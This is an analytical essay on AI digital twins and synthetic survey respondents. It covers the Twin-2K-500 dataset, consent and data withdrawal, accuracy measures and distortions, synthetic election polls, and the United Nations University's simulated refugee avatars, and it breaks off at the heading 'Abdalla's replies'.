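A firm can retire a digital twin only while it controls every copy of the underlying data. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University gave up that control by publishing Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions, so that anyone could build and test twins of the participants. Other researchers have copied social media accounts whose owners never joined a study. People lose track of their simulations in both cases, but the Columbia participants know they answered questions, and the Columbia team can still contact them.

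### What the Columbia participants gave and what they knew

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) recruited participants for *Twin-2K-500* through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. From late January 2025, the participants filled in four online questionnaires, which took just under two and a half hours on average and earned them $37.

Besides answering questions about their opinions, participants took tests of reasoning, numeracy and financial literacy. They rated 21 symptoms of anxiety and completed a standard depression questionnaire, which includes questions about guilt, crying and feelings of failure. They also wrote at least three sentences each on the person they would like to be, the person they ought to be and the person they actually are.

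The researchers told participants at the outset that there would be four rounds and a bonus for finishing them all, and checked that they had understood. Their account of the recruitment doesn't mention telling participants that their answers would be used to simulate them or posted online, though a consent form may well have covered both. The study was exempt from full ethics review as a "benign" exercise in which adults answer questions. That fairly describes filling in questionnaires, but the exemption concerns the risk of answering, not the risk that strangers will spend years questioning a model of someone who disclosed her depression. Columbia's ethics board did approve the creation of twins for a later study, but board approval doesn't inform participants.

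### A record that anyone can download

The Twin-2K-500 dataset is on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to its documentation, each entry contains a participant's code number, the complete survey with her answers, a summary of her, and a version formatted for software. A few lines of code load the dataset, and her answers can then be put into a prompt.

This openness is scientifically useful because anyone can check Columbia's accuracy figures. Outsiders can't easily check the Stanford team's, because it restricts access to its interviews. But openness also removes any limit on what the data can be used for. In *Database Report* (2025), the version of the paper published in *Marketing Science*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues hope that others will explore uses including targeting, negotiations, and mental health and counselling. Participants' answers about anxiety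 could then help a company decide whom to target.

If a participant asked to be removed, the researchers could delete her entry from Hugging Face, including any earlier versions, but not from other people's computers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports about 15,000 downloads. Many of these may be repeats, but even a few hundred holders would be hard to trace, and nobody could verify that they had all deleted it. Both Columbia teams also fine-tuned a model on participants' answers, and deleting a file doesn't undo that. Someone could also keep her twin running without the whole file, since Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full answers worked about as well.

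The Columbia team withholds the Prolific ID that would connect each entry to an account. This protects participants, although someone who knows one of them well might still recognise her from her self-description, religion, income band and household size. It also means that if a stranger notices a twin producing something false or defamatory, only the team can warn the person the twin imitates. The team has already invited participants back for further studies, and could use the same channel to send each of them her code number. She could then find her record and question her twin to see how it answers for her, though this wouldn't recover the copies.

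### How accurate the twins are

The further studies are the best evidence on what such a participant would see. Peng and colleagues (Science Advances, 2026) ran 19 new studies on 1,784 of the participants and put the same questions to their digital twins. They compared 164 outcomes, chosen in advance, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Using new questions matters because earlier tests had relied on well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in a language model's training data.

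The researchers built the twins with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They gave the model all of a participant's earlier answers, only her 14 demographic facts, or no information about her.

| What the model had | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
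| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here gives credit for near misses, unlike the Stanford team's figures for the General Social Survey, which count only exact matches:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ width of the scale)

Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others have twins that gave higher answers than other twins. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

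Accuracy can be reasonably good even when the correlation is near 0.2. For example, suppose five people rate a proposed tax from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour).

| Person | Own answer | Twin's answer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ella | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The average distance is 1.6 points on a scale six points wide, so accuracy is 1 − 1.6/6, or 0.73. The correlation is 0.20. A program that answered 4 for everybody would also score 0.73, without any information about them. Ana and Ella are at opposite ends of the scale, yet their twins give the same answer. A client who read that the twins were "73% accurate" could not tell from that figure that one person strongly opposed the tax and another strongly supported it.

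This is close to what happened in the real studies. Giving a model over 500 answers from each person raised its accuracy by only 0.014 compared with a model given no information about the person, and by no statistically significant amount compared with one given their demographics. The answers did help the model rank people, which is why the correlation rose. To speak in a person's name, a twin has to estimate whether that person would agree with a policy. Peng and colleagues conclude that twins are barely useful for this, though somewhat useful for estimating who is more receptive to a policy than someone else.

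The 2024 Stanford paper reported much higher correlations, partly because the researchers calculated them across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. The typical answer varies from question to question. If nearly everyone rates honesty above wealth, a twin that does the same will correlate well with the person it simulates, even if it captures nothing distinctive about her.

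The main obstacle, however, may be the personal data rather than the language model. Peng and colleagues gave the same data to a conventional statistical model, which they also trained on up to 650 participants' real answers to the question it had to predict. Its average correlation stayed below 0.29. A person's answers to 500 questions are apparently not much help in predicting her answer to an unrelated one, so a more capable language model might not do much better with the same data.

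### Five ways the twins were wrong

Peng and colleagues sort the errors into five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, which means the twins were too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were on average closer to the model's answers without personal data than to the participants' own. The second is stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still to those the model gave from demographics alone. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* explains that a twin might therefore answer as an average "woman" instead of as one particular woman.

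The third, representation bias, is that twins are less accurate for some groups than for others. The fourth is ideological. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people than the participants' did, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. The twins also rated online targeting as less intrusive. This last error is a problem because advertisers are among the likely buyers of simulated consumers, and they would like to hear that people mind targeting less.

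The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality, which means that twins show more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they simulate. Toubia and colleagues had already seen this when they asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Nearly 99% of the twins answered correctly, compared with about 10% of the participants.

Some of the errors reversed people's choices. Toubia and colleagues asked participants to imagine a flu with a 10% chance of killing them and a vaccine that would prevent it but had a 5% chance of killing them. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did, so at least four in ten participants had a twin that made the opposite choice. Toubia and colleagues also report that about 45% of participants supported increasing deportations of people in the country illegally, compared with 26% of their twins. Even if the twins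 chose more sensibly in one or both cases, a twin that improves on a person's opinions without asking her is no longer representing her.

### Whose twins were less accurate

To find out whose twins were least accurate, Peng and colleagues calculated each twin's accuracy across all the questions its participant had answered. They then trained a statistical model to predict that accuracy from the participant's demographic details, and varied one detail at a time. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. They also tended to be more accurate for people with moderate political views than for the very liberal or very conservative, and for people who attended religious services moderately often.

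The most likely explanation for the differences by education and income is that educated, better-off people wrote more of the text that language models learn from. Part of the political difference may arise because, if twins' answers cluster together, as they did for Ana and Ella, people at either end of a scale will be furthest from their twins. The people whose twins are least accurate are often those with the least money and schooling, who probably also have the least means of finding out and complaining.

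More and better personal data may help. In the November 2026 revision of the Stanford study, Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to measure eight distortions, several of which Peng and colleagues had also found. On the General Social Survey, twins built from demographics were hardly more accurate than a program that gave everyone the sample's most common answer. For the typical distortion, twins built from both an interview and survey answers closed about half of the gap between the demographic twins and the real participants. A model fine-tuned on other participants' answers closed 69%. In the economic games, though, richer data did not make the twins less rational.

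These results are much better than Columbia's. On survey questions with ordered answers, the Stanford twins' correlation with their originals was 0.64, though it was calculated differently. The newer model and the two-hour interviews may be part of the reason. But the General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which also come up when people talk about their lives, while many of Columbia's questions were about unfamiliar situations. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantively with the interview, but a person's answer is still easier to predict when the question resembles something they have talked about.

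Richer data could plausibly improve accuracy most for poorer and less educated people, because data collected directly from them adds more when a model has learned less about people like them. The eight measures can't show whether this happens, since they describe the sample as a whole. Twins could become more accurate for graduates but not for people who left school early, and the overall figures would still improve. Anyone who wants to use twins to represent a whole population should publish their accuracy for each group.

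To be simulated more faithfully, a participant has to disclose more personal data, and if the dataset is public, anyone may then download it. A poorer participant may therefore have to choose between accepting a twin that misrepresents her and letting strangers obtain a very accurate description of her.

### Copies of people who never took part

Twin-2K-500's participants knew that they were in a study, but researchers can also build twins from data that people supplied for other purposes. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), for example, builds individual twins from existing socio-economic survey records about individuals, which cover topics such as work, family and household equipment. Researchers can also build twins from social media data without using a survey.

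In *Clones in the Machine* (2025), a short critique of the practice, Brooke distinguishes user-driven cloning, in which people volunteer their data for research, from researcher-driven cloning, in which researchers take it from public platforms without explicit consent. Brooke's main example of the second is a 2024 study by Puri, Hassler and colleagues in PLOS ONE. They downloaded the histories of more than 10,000 users from a network that shared misinformation and used them to reconstruct the network as an agent-based model, a simulation in which small programs, here one for each user, interact. They then altered the algorithms to see how the interactions changed. An ethics board approved the study and considered explicit consent unnecessary because the data were public. Brooke mentions no attempt to tell the users.

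*SocioVerse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) works on a far larger scale. It is a framework for simulating societies with AI agents, and it draws on what its title calls "A Pool of 10 Million Real-World Users". One illustration concerns public reactions to Ukraine. Most of the researchers are at Fudan University in Shanghai, but two work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. A paper can't list ten million people, so a user who read about SocioVerse would not learn from it whether she was in the pool. Removing her would hardly affect the results, because the simulation only needs a plausible crowd.

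Social media users have shown that they want a say in how their data is used. Brooke recalls that in 2023 users of Reddit and of the programming forum Stack Overflow deleted their own contributions to protest the sites' plans to let AI companies train on them. In September 2024, many people on Meta's platforms reposted a notice refusing the company permission to use their data. The notice had no legal effect. Deleting a post may keep it out of later data collection, but it doesn't change a clone made from an earlier download.

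### The case for copying public posts

Researchers who copy accounts can offer three defences. The first, which the ethics board accepted for Puri and colleagues, is that the posts were public. This justifies a good deal, since historians and journalists quote public statements without permission, and people who spread falsehoods to thousands of readers can't reasonably expect to go unstudied. But someone who posts in public has agreed, at most, to let others read and discuss what she wrote. A clone does things she never did, such as passing on a rumour that the researchers have just introduced. Brooke makes this distinction between public data and a replica, and adds that people express their politics differently in private groups and in public threads. A clone built only from public threads will represent how someone performs for an audience as if it were all of her opinions.

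Still, the force of Brooke's objection depends on what the clone does. If it only determines how likely an account is to pass on a message about vaccines, it is close to the ordinary statistical modelling that people accept from pollsters and insurers. But a language model that writes new posts in a user's style, under her username, attributes to her things she never said. Brooke compares copying public data without consent to the practices of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. That goes too far for a study of how misinformation spreads, because the researchers weren't trying to influence the people they copied. The comparison would be fairer if a campaign used the same clones to find the messages that worked best on those people.

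The second defence is that such studies publish only aggregate results. If a paper reports that a change to the algorithm cut the spread of a rumour by a fifth, readers can't tell what any one clone did, so they won't attribute it to the person copied. This answers the charge of misrepresenting an individual in public, but it doesn't cover the clones that remain on the researchers' computers. Each still corresponds to one account, and someone could question it separately or leak it.

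Averaging the answers of many twins cancels out random errors but not errors in the same direction. In the Columbia studies, the twins' average answer differed significantly from the participants' on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The typical difference was about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread. Peng and colleagues calculate that this makes the average of all the twins about as reliable as the average of ten real people. Clones of social media users may do better or worse, but even ten million of them could all be wrong in the same way. Researchers could, for instance, undercount supporters of deportation by nearly half without misquoting any of them.

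The third defence is that asking for consent is impractical. Researchers would have to contact thousands of strangers, many of whom have abandoned their accounts. Those who agreed would probably differ from those who refused, and people who spread misinformation on purpose would be especially likely to refuse. A study limited to those who agreed could badly underestimate the problem. This is the strongest of the three arguments and one reason data protection law makes some exceptions for research.

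But it is an argument only against asking everyone in advance, and researchers have other options. They could announce a study after collecting the data, when the announcement could no longer change what people had posted. They could also set up a page where users enter their account name, learn whether they are in the simulation, and ask to be removed. A platform could even notify people individually, since it can easily show a message to every active user. If Xiaohongshu's own users were in SocioVerse's pool, the company could have told them.

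Brooke would go further and require research on digital clones to pass the same ethical review as research on human participants. People would donate their data to repositories that serve only non-commercial academic research. An online dashboard would notify them of each use, summarise the study's findings, and let them withdraw from future studies at any time. This would give people much of what Twin-2K-500's participants lack. But withdrawing from future studies wouldn't affect clones that already exist, and a summary of a study's findings wouldn't show a person what her own clone did, so she couldn't correct it.

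A dashboard also needs a link between each clone and a real account, but researchers often destroy or hide such links to protect privacy. Under the Columbia arrangement, one team keeps the link and everyone else works without it. This could solve the problem if that team is willing to pass messages in both directions. It would work better if outsiders sent their questions to the team and received only the answers, because the team could then record every use of a twin and stop using it when the person it simulates asked.

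## Synthetic voters and survey respondents built from demographic profiles

A synthetic respondent built from a demographic profile usually doesn't represent a specific real person, so a research team has no one to contact about it. Clients buy these respondents' answers by the thousand in place of a poll or a focus group. The answers can misdescribe a group of millions without misquoting any one member, and the group's members have no transcripts to delete or digital twins to inspect.

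### How a synthetic poll works

Verasight, an American survey company, made synthetic polls of 14 Senate races in autumn 2026 and explained its procedure in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* The company began with a population table of 21 million cells, each of which contained the number of people with a particular combination of traits, such as age, sex, education and state. It adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and survey figures on how many Americans identify with each party.

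The operator then draws profiles at random, in proportion to the size of each cell. If 3% of a state's adults are Hispanic men under 30, about 30 profiles in 1,000 will describe one. Verasight drew 1,000 profiles for each state. A program turns each profile into a short description and sends it to the model with a question. Some operators take a single answer, but Verasight extracted probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, so one profile might count as 0.62 of a vote for the Democrat and 0.38 for the Republican.

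Last, the operator adds up the answers:

estimate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here w is each group's share of the population, and p is the share of that group's synthetic respondents who gave a particular answer. Every w comes from real records, but the model generates every p, so everything the poll reports about what people think comes from the model.

For this reason, a large synthetic sample is not a sign of quality. If the model is wrong about young Hispanic men, generating 100,000 profiles instead of 1,000 will not correct the error.

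### From research method to product

Argyle and colleagues made the idea widely known in 2023 with *Out of One, Many*. They gave a language model descriptions of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and asked how each would vote. The predictions matched the participants' real choices 90% of the time, according to Verasight. The descriptions included party identification and ideology, which made the task fairly easy, since most people who call themselves Democrats vote for Democrats.

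Bisbee (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT take on different personas and rate how warmly it felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those in an academic survey, but the individual ratings varied much less than real people's.

Pollsters have good reasons to want a substitute for interviews. The response rate to phone polls by Pew Research Center, an American research institute, fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% by 2018, according to Berger, Schneier and colleagues. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*.

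Aaru, a New York start-up, sells forecasts from populations of AI agents with demographic profiles, and has simulated both elections and markets. Political campaigns can now run focus groups of synthetic voters. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes the practice in government as still emerging, and warns that synthetic publics will "fail confidently and persuasively". Pew has ruled the method out for its own polls. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is, and is not, using AI* that "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys."

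### Rules for political parties

*Fake Plastic Voters*, by Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and colleagues, sets out rules for political parties considering simulated focus groups. Novelli explained the rules in a podcast interview, *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026). Under these rules, a party should first ask what it wants the focus group for. If it wants to learn how voters feel about an issue and make sense of it, it should not use simulated voters, because much of what a real focus group reveals comes from participants' silences, embarrassment and body language.

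Whether a party may test a message or position on simulated voters depends on how much is at stake and how closely they resemble real ones. Novelli treats internal brainstorming as low-risk and a decision to enter an alliance with another party as high-risk. Personas invented by a chatbot resemble real voters least. Chatbots imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly, and outliers matter in politics because they change other people's minds. Digital twins of actual voters resemble them most but need the most computing and raise the most legal problems. Novelli therefore prefers a synthetic population that reproduces the statistical spread of voters' characteristics without copying any individual.

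These rules are sensible for a party that wants to avoid misleading itself, but they do little for voters. In Novelli's examples, the risk is that the party makes a bad decision, and the rules as Novelli describes them give voters no way to learn that a party has simulated them. The preferred option, a synthetic population, also avoids legal trouble partly because it contains no real person who could object, as a voter might object to a twin built from her data.

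### What the tests found

Pew won't publish synthetic surveys as polls, but it has tested them. Its researchers gave AI models profile information and compared the synthetic answers with the results of high-quality polls. They tested general opinion, topical questions and factual knowledge, and compared results across models. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

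Those two errors can both occur when a model overestimates how strongly group membership predicts opinion. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, such a model might report 90% and 10%. This widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 80 and makes each group look almost unanimous.

Verasight found the opposite in its Senate polls. The differences between groups of synthetic voters, such as older and younger ones, were usually in the right direction but too small. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) helps to reconcile the two results. It compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven topics from health to crime. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Sometimes two models misrepresented the same group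 in different ways on the same question. A client therefore can't correct the results by assuming that the model always overstates differences.

Ratto also found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than if they had given every group the survey's average answer. The comparison slightly favors the average, because someone has to survey real people to know it. Still, demographic detail is supposed to help a synthetic poll describe particular groups, and here it made the description worse than ignoring the groups would have. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions about access to services, the models' answers left out differences that real people had reported from their own lives.

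Forecasting an election is a harder test because the results can't be in the model's training data. Verasight fixed its forecasts five weeks before the vote and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

| | Synthetic polls | Averages of real polls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
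| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. The synthetic polls did worse, but not disastrously, given that they required no interviews. They were least accurate for young people, independents and those who hadn't voted in 2024, whose choices are hardest to predict from a profile. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it published its forecasting method and the election results are public.

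Opinion on new issues is harder to simulate than elections. Morris, Leff and Enns, who also wrote the Senate study, report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Larger models and more data didn't help. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model has plenty of published results to draw on, but clients usually want a simulated answer because nobody has asked the question yet.

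### When 70% becomes 95%

A hypothetical city health department wants to know whether residents would rather book clinic appointments by phone or online. Among residents over 65, 70% prefer the phone, but in the simulation the department buys, 95% do.

| Group | Share of residents | Really prefer the phone | Prefer it in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 50% | 43.75% |
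| Whole city | 100% | 54% | 54% |

If the city has 200,000 residents over 65, 60,000 of them would rather book online, but the simulation shows only 10,000. Officials conclude that older patients don't want online booking and exclude them from it.

The department is unlikely to notice the two errors. They cancel out, so its citywide figure is exactly right, and comparing it with an ordinary citywide poll would be reassuring. The 95% figure also fits what many officials already believe about old people and computers.

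An older woman who books everything online knows that the figure doesn't describe her, but it could still be right, since the simulation includes 5% who think as she does. If she were checking a digital twin of herself, she could point to an answer and say that she never held that view. To challenge a figure about a whole group, she would need to know what other people over 65 think, because her own opinion is hardly any evidence.

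She wouldn't need to ask many people. If she asked 20 chosen at random from the group, she could expect about 14 to prefer the phone. If the true figure were 95%, the chance of finding 14 or fewer would be about one in 3,000. But her friends are not a random sample, and she has no list of residents to draw one from. The department has a list but no reason to suspect that it should use it.

Even if she learned the truth, she might struggle to find allies. The 70% who prefer the phone got what they wanted. A charity for older people could complain on the group's behalf, but if it had been campaigning to keep telephone booking, the inflated figure would help it. Such surrogates tend to speak for a group's majority, and the people wronged by the simulation are in the minority.

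She can't correct the simulation the way someone could correct a digital twin, either. If the operator let her change the answer of the profile most like her, she would also be answering for thousands of other women of her age and education, and she has no more authority to do that than the model had. Withdrawal doesn't make sense either, because deleting every profile like hers would remove all those women from the results without asking them.

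Some operators take their profiles from real people. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Verasight surveyed 2,000 adults, then had a model guess their answers from their demographic traits. Pew calls its own synthetic respondents "digital twins". A participant in such a study could in principle find the row containing her traits. But when the model has only demographics, it would treat anyone with the same traits the same way, so she would recognise her age and income but find nothing specific to her.

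An error as large as the one in this example is plausible. Futurism reports an experiment in which an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 percentage points. A campaign that relied on that figure might see little point in talking to the Black voters who approved of him.

### Harm to the group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson named such errors in a 2025 article on language models that replace human participants. A model misportrays a group when its answers are closer to what outsiders imagine the group thinks than to what its members say. This can happen because outsiders write much of the text about a group, and writers seldom state their demographic details with their opinions. A model flattens a group when it makes members sound more alike than they are, because training favours the most likely answer over the range of answers. The clinic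 simulation made both errors. Wang and colleagues also warn that prompting by identity treats a trait such as race or gender as if it explained a person's opinions.

Better models could reduce the first two harms, but they would still leave real people out. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew et al., 2024) reviewed proposals to replace research participants with language models and found that the usual motives were to save money and to make data more diverse. Simulating a member of a neglected group may make the data look more diverse, but no one from that group takes part. If asked, the 60,000 older residents who would book online might also have told the department about bad eyesight or confusing menus.

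Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raised a further worry with Karpas. Politicians help decide what the public thinks about. If they take their idea of public opinion from AI and repeat it to the public, people's shared sense of what others believe will rest on something artificial. An older resident who hears that 95% of her generation want the telephone may conclude that she is the odd one out and keep quiet.

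### Polls also speak for people nobody asked

Defenders of simulation can reply that ordinary polls also describe people who never answered. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 people in February 2026 and used their answers to describe all adults in the country.

Unlike simulated respondents, people invited to take a poll can refuse. Pew invited 5,854 members of its panel to a poll, and 735 of them did not take part. The response rate was only 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or later left it. Refusing protects a person's privacy and time, but pollsters can still estimate that person's views because they give extra weight to respondents who resemble the people who are missing.

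Refusals to answer polls matter more collectively than individually. They lower the response rate, which pollsters publish and critics use to challenge the polls, and if enough people refused, polling would become impossible. A simulation has no response rate. It can assign firm opinions to people who distrust pollsters, dislike the question or have never thought about it, and the results don't show that the real people would have declined to answer.

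A stronger advantage of polls is that anyone with enough money can check one by asking new people the same question. Pew's margin of sampling error was 1.6 points, so a very different result from a second survey would suggest that something had gone wrong. Rerunning a simulation doesn't provide this check. The health department could rerun its simulation every week and get 95% every time, even if that figure were wrong. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues surveyed people about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and also generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. According to *Consistently Wrong* (2026), on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, the synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing themselves without becoming equally good at reproducing people.

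Simulation results can also change for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Changing the order of the details in a profile can move the overall estimate by ten points or more. A difference between two runs therefore doesn't show that the public has changed its mind, and even matching results may be wrong. The client would need a survey of real people to settle the matter, but bought the simulation to avoid paying for one.

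Pollsters can face consequences when others check their data. *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 to fabricating survey data, after FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, examined its raw data and asked it to comment. Another site, Decision Desk HQ, removed 17 Wedgewood polls from its averages. The process took four months, and the voters whom Wedgewood had misrepresented played no part in it. But outsiders could catch the firm because a poll's raw data are supposed to record what people said, and inspectors can look for signs that they don't. Raw data from a simulation would show only that the operator had run the simulation it advertised.

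The defence therefore succeeds against the claim that people must consent before anyone estimates their opinions, since polls don't meet that standard either. It doesn't excuse an operator who reports a group's opinions without checking them against what people in the group actually say. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but maintains that the point of polling is to ask real people about their views.

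### A benchmark for simulated groups

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public participation in AI, has designed a test that could do some of this checking. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes how to measure how well language models predict the opinions of demographic groups. The tester gives a model a profile, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and some of that group's real answers. For example, 70% might find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable. The model then predicts what percentage of the group chose each answer to a question it hasn't seen, such as one about bonds with chatbots. The tester compares the prediction with the group's real answers in Global Dialogues, CIP's international consultations on AI.

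The framework's best feature is that it tests models on the whole division of opinion. A test of the majority view alone would give the clinic simulation full marks, since most older residents do prefer the phone, but CIP's would penalise it for being 25 points out. The framework also compares how well a model performs for different populations, so a good overall score need not hide poor results for one of them.

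A good score still wouldn't guarantee much about a particular synthetic poll. CIP gives the model real answers from the group, while many operators give it only demographics. The pilot questions come from consultations about AI, and Ratto's and Verasight's results both show that accuracy depends heavily on the subject. CIP says the framework can be extended to any survey data, and an operator could use it with questions close to the client's own. The operator should then include Ratto's comparison and report whether the model did better than giving every group the average answer.

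CIP expects the framework to serve users, communities and institutions. Institutions would benefit most directly, because they could choose a better model before testing a policy on simulated voters. An individual user would learn less. CIP says the benchmark would help her trust a model as a proxy for her own interests, but even a model that correctly predicted a 70–30 split in her group would be wrong about three members in ten if it gave each of them the majority view.

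CIP offers communities useful information, either "rigorous reassurance" that a model represents them fairly or evidence that it stereotypes them. If CIP published errors for each group on its planned leaderboard, the older woman who books online could cite them to the health department. But in Grant and Keohane's terms, she would have information without a sanction. People in her group don't choose the questions or decide how large an error is acceptable, and they can't stop the department from using a model that fails.

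Members of a group would have more power if an operator had to tell them about a simulation before a public body relied on it, and publish the prompts and the estimates for each group. A public body could also be required to interview a small random sample from any group whose services it plans to change. In the clinic example, interviewing 100 older patients would estimate the true figure to within about nine points, enough to rule out 95%. The department could also ask them why they prefer the phone.

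## The United Nations University's simulated refugees

Aid agencies have trouble interviewing refugees who have just fled a war, or the fighters they fled from. In May 2025 the Centre for Policy Research at the United Nations University (UNU), a think tank within the UN, published an experiment in simulating both. "Ask Amina" is a video avatar of a middle-aged Sudanese woman in Metche, a refugee camp in eastern Chad. "Ask Abdalla" is an avatar of a young commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group whose violence has driven many people out of Darfur and into camps like Metche.

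Neither avatar copies a real individual. In *Does the United Nations need agents?*, the working paper on the project, Albrecht (2025) calls both hypothetical and notes that personas based on real people would raise harder questions of consent. But aid workers were meant to ask Amina what refugees experience, need and feel, so the avatar still represents the people of Metche.

### How the personas worked

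The team built both avatars with HeyGen, a commercial avatar service that relies on OpenAI's language models. Each persona had its own knowledge base of several dozen surveys, reports and studies and a similar number of cultural items, such as folklore, religious texts, local news and posts from diaspora forums. The avatars use retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions. When a user asks whether Amina feels safe outside the camp, a program finds the most relevant passages in her knowledge base and passes them to the model, which writes a likely answer for someone of her age, sex and situation.

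Albrecht's main idea is that an AI "anthropologist agent" should assemble the knowledge base. It would find existing research, collect what a community has written and made, analyse it under a code of research ethics, and keep it up to date. The paper says the pilot's material was collected automatically with software from the company Novapersonas, but also that the pilot fell far short of the full design. SCTY's *Ask Amina* (2025), an account by someone who builds similar personas and attended the project's launch workshop, says that the data were not gathered autonomously and that the avatars had no goals, planning or memory. The disagreement matters for accountability because, if a person chose the documents, refugees could ask that person why one report was included and another left out.

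Internet access around Darfur is poor, partly because combatants have destroyed telecommunications equipment. Albrecht points out that nearby towns and the diaspora still produce plenty of online material. A woman in Metche who has no phone is therefore represented partly by posts from people who live elsewhere.

Amina's replies contain fillers such as "ya" and "mhmm", which make them sound like testimony, but fillers are easy to produce. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) includes a prompt for making a model act as a refugee, hesitate, use simple words and voice whichever unmet needs the researchers have entered in a spreadsheet. One of the transcripts is set in a camp in Chad. The researchers wanted test material for software that sorts interview answers, so nobody took the transcripts as evidence of what refugees need.

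### Sixteen answers out of twenty

To test Amina, the team asked it 20 questions based on four publications about refugees in Chad, all of which they had kept out of its knowledge base. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees. Sixteen did, which gave the 80% accuracy that UNU publicised. These are the four misses:

| Question | Real refugees | Amina |
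|---|---|---|
| Do you have anaemia? | Over 80% did | Had no diagnosis |
| Are you vaccinated against measles? | 96.4% were | Wasn't sure, and described vaccination as hard to get |
| Have you received an education? | 77% of women had not | Had some schooling in Sudan |
| Did your children attend school in Sudan in 2023? | 54% of households said no | Yes |

Counting the first answer as a miss is harsh, since nutrition surveys normally establish anaemia with a blood test and a real refugee might not know she had it. The second miss could have done harm, because Albrecht suggests using Amina to make a quick case to donors about whom to help first. If the survey figure still held, a donor who acted on Amina's answer would have paid to vaccinate people who were already vaccinated. The last two misses make Amina's family better educated than most.

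The 80% is also less impressive than it sounds. Twelve of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the majority answer was yes for ten of them. Amina matched the majority on eight of the 12, while a program that always answered "yes" would have matched it on ten.

Eight questions came from a single Norwegian Refugee Council article, and two of them ask, in different words, whether most of the refugees are women and children. Amina answered both by saying that they make up nearly 90%, the same figure the article gives. A mother in the camp would be unlikely to quote a percentage, so the figure may well have been in the model's training data. Albrecht acknowledges that commercial providers do not fully disclose what that data contains.

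Not all the real answers came from people in Amina's position. Two of the surveys date from 2021, but Amina told a 404 Media reporter that it had fled Sudan in June 2023 (*The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*). Another survey covered new arrivals at two border crossings in autumn 2024. The test also counts the majority answer as correct, so Amina got full marks for saying it had borrowed money, as 58% of refugees had, although that answer is wrong for the other 42%.

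Albrecht calls the test preliminary and warns that the sample is small and that Amina may answer the same question differently next time. The larger problem is that nearly all the questions are about circumstances, such as food, schooling and the journey to Chad. The answers do not show whether Amina can predict what refugees want, which an agency would most need to know before designing a programme.

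### Abdalla's replies

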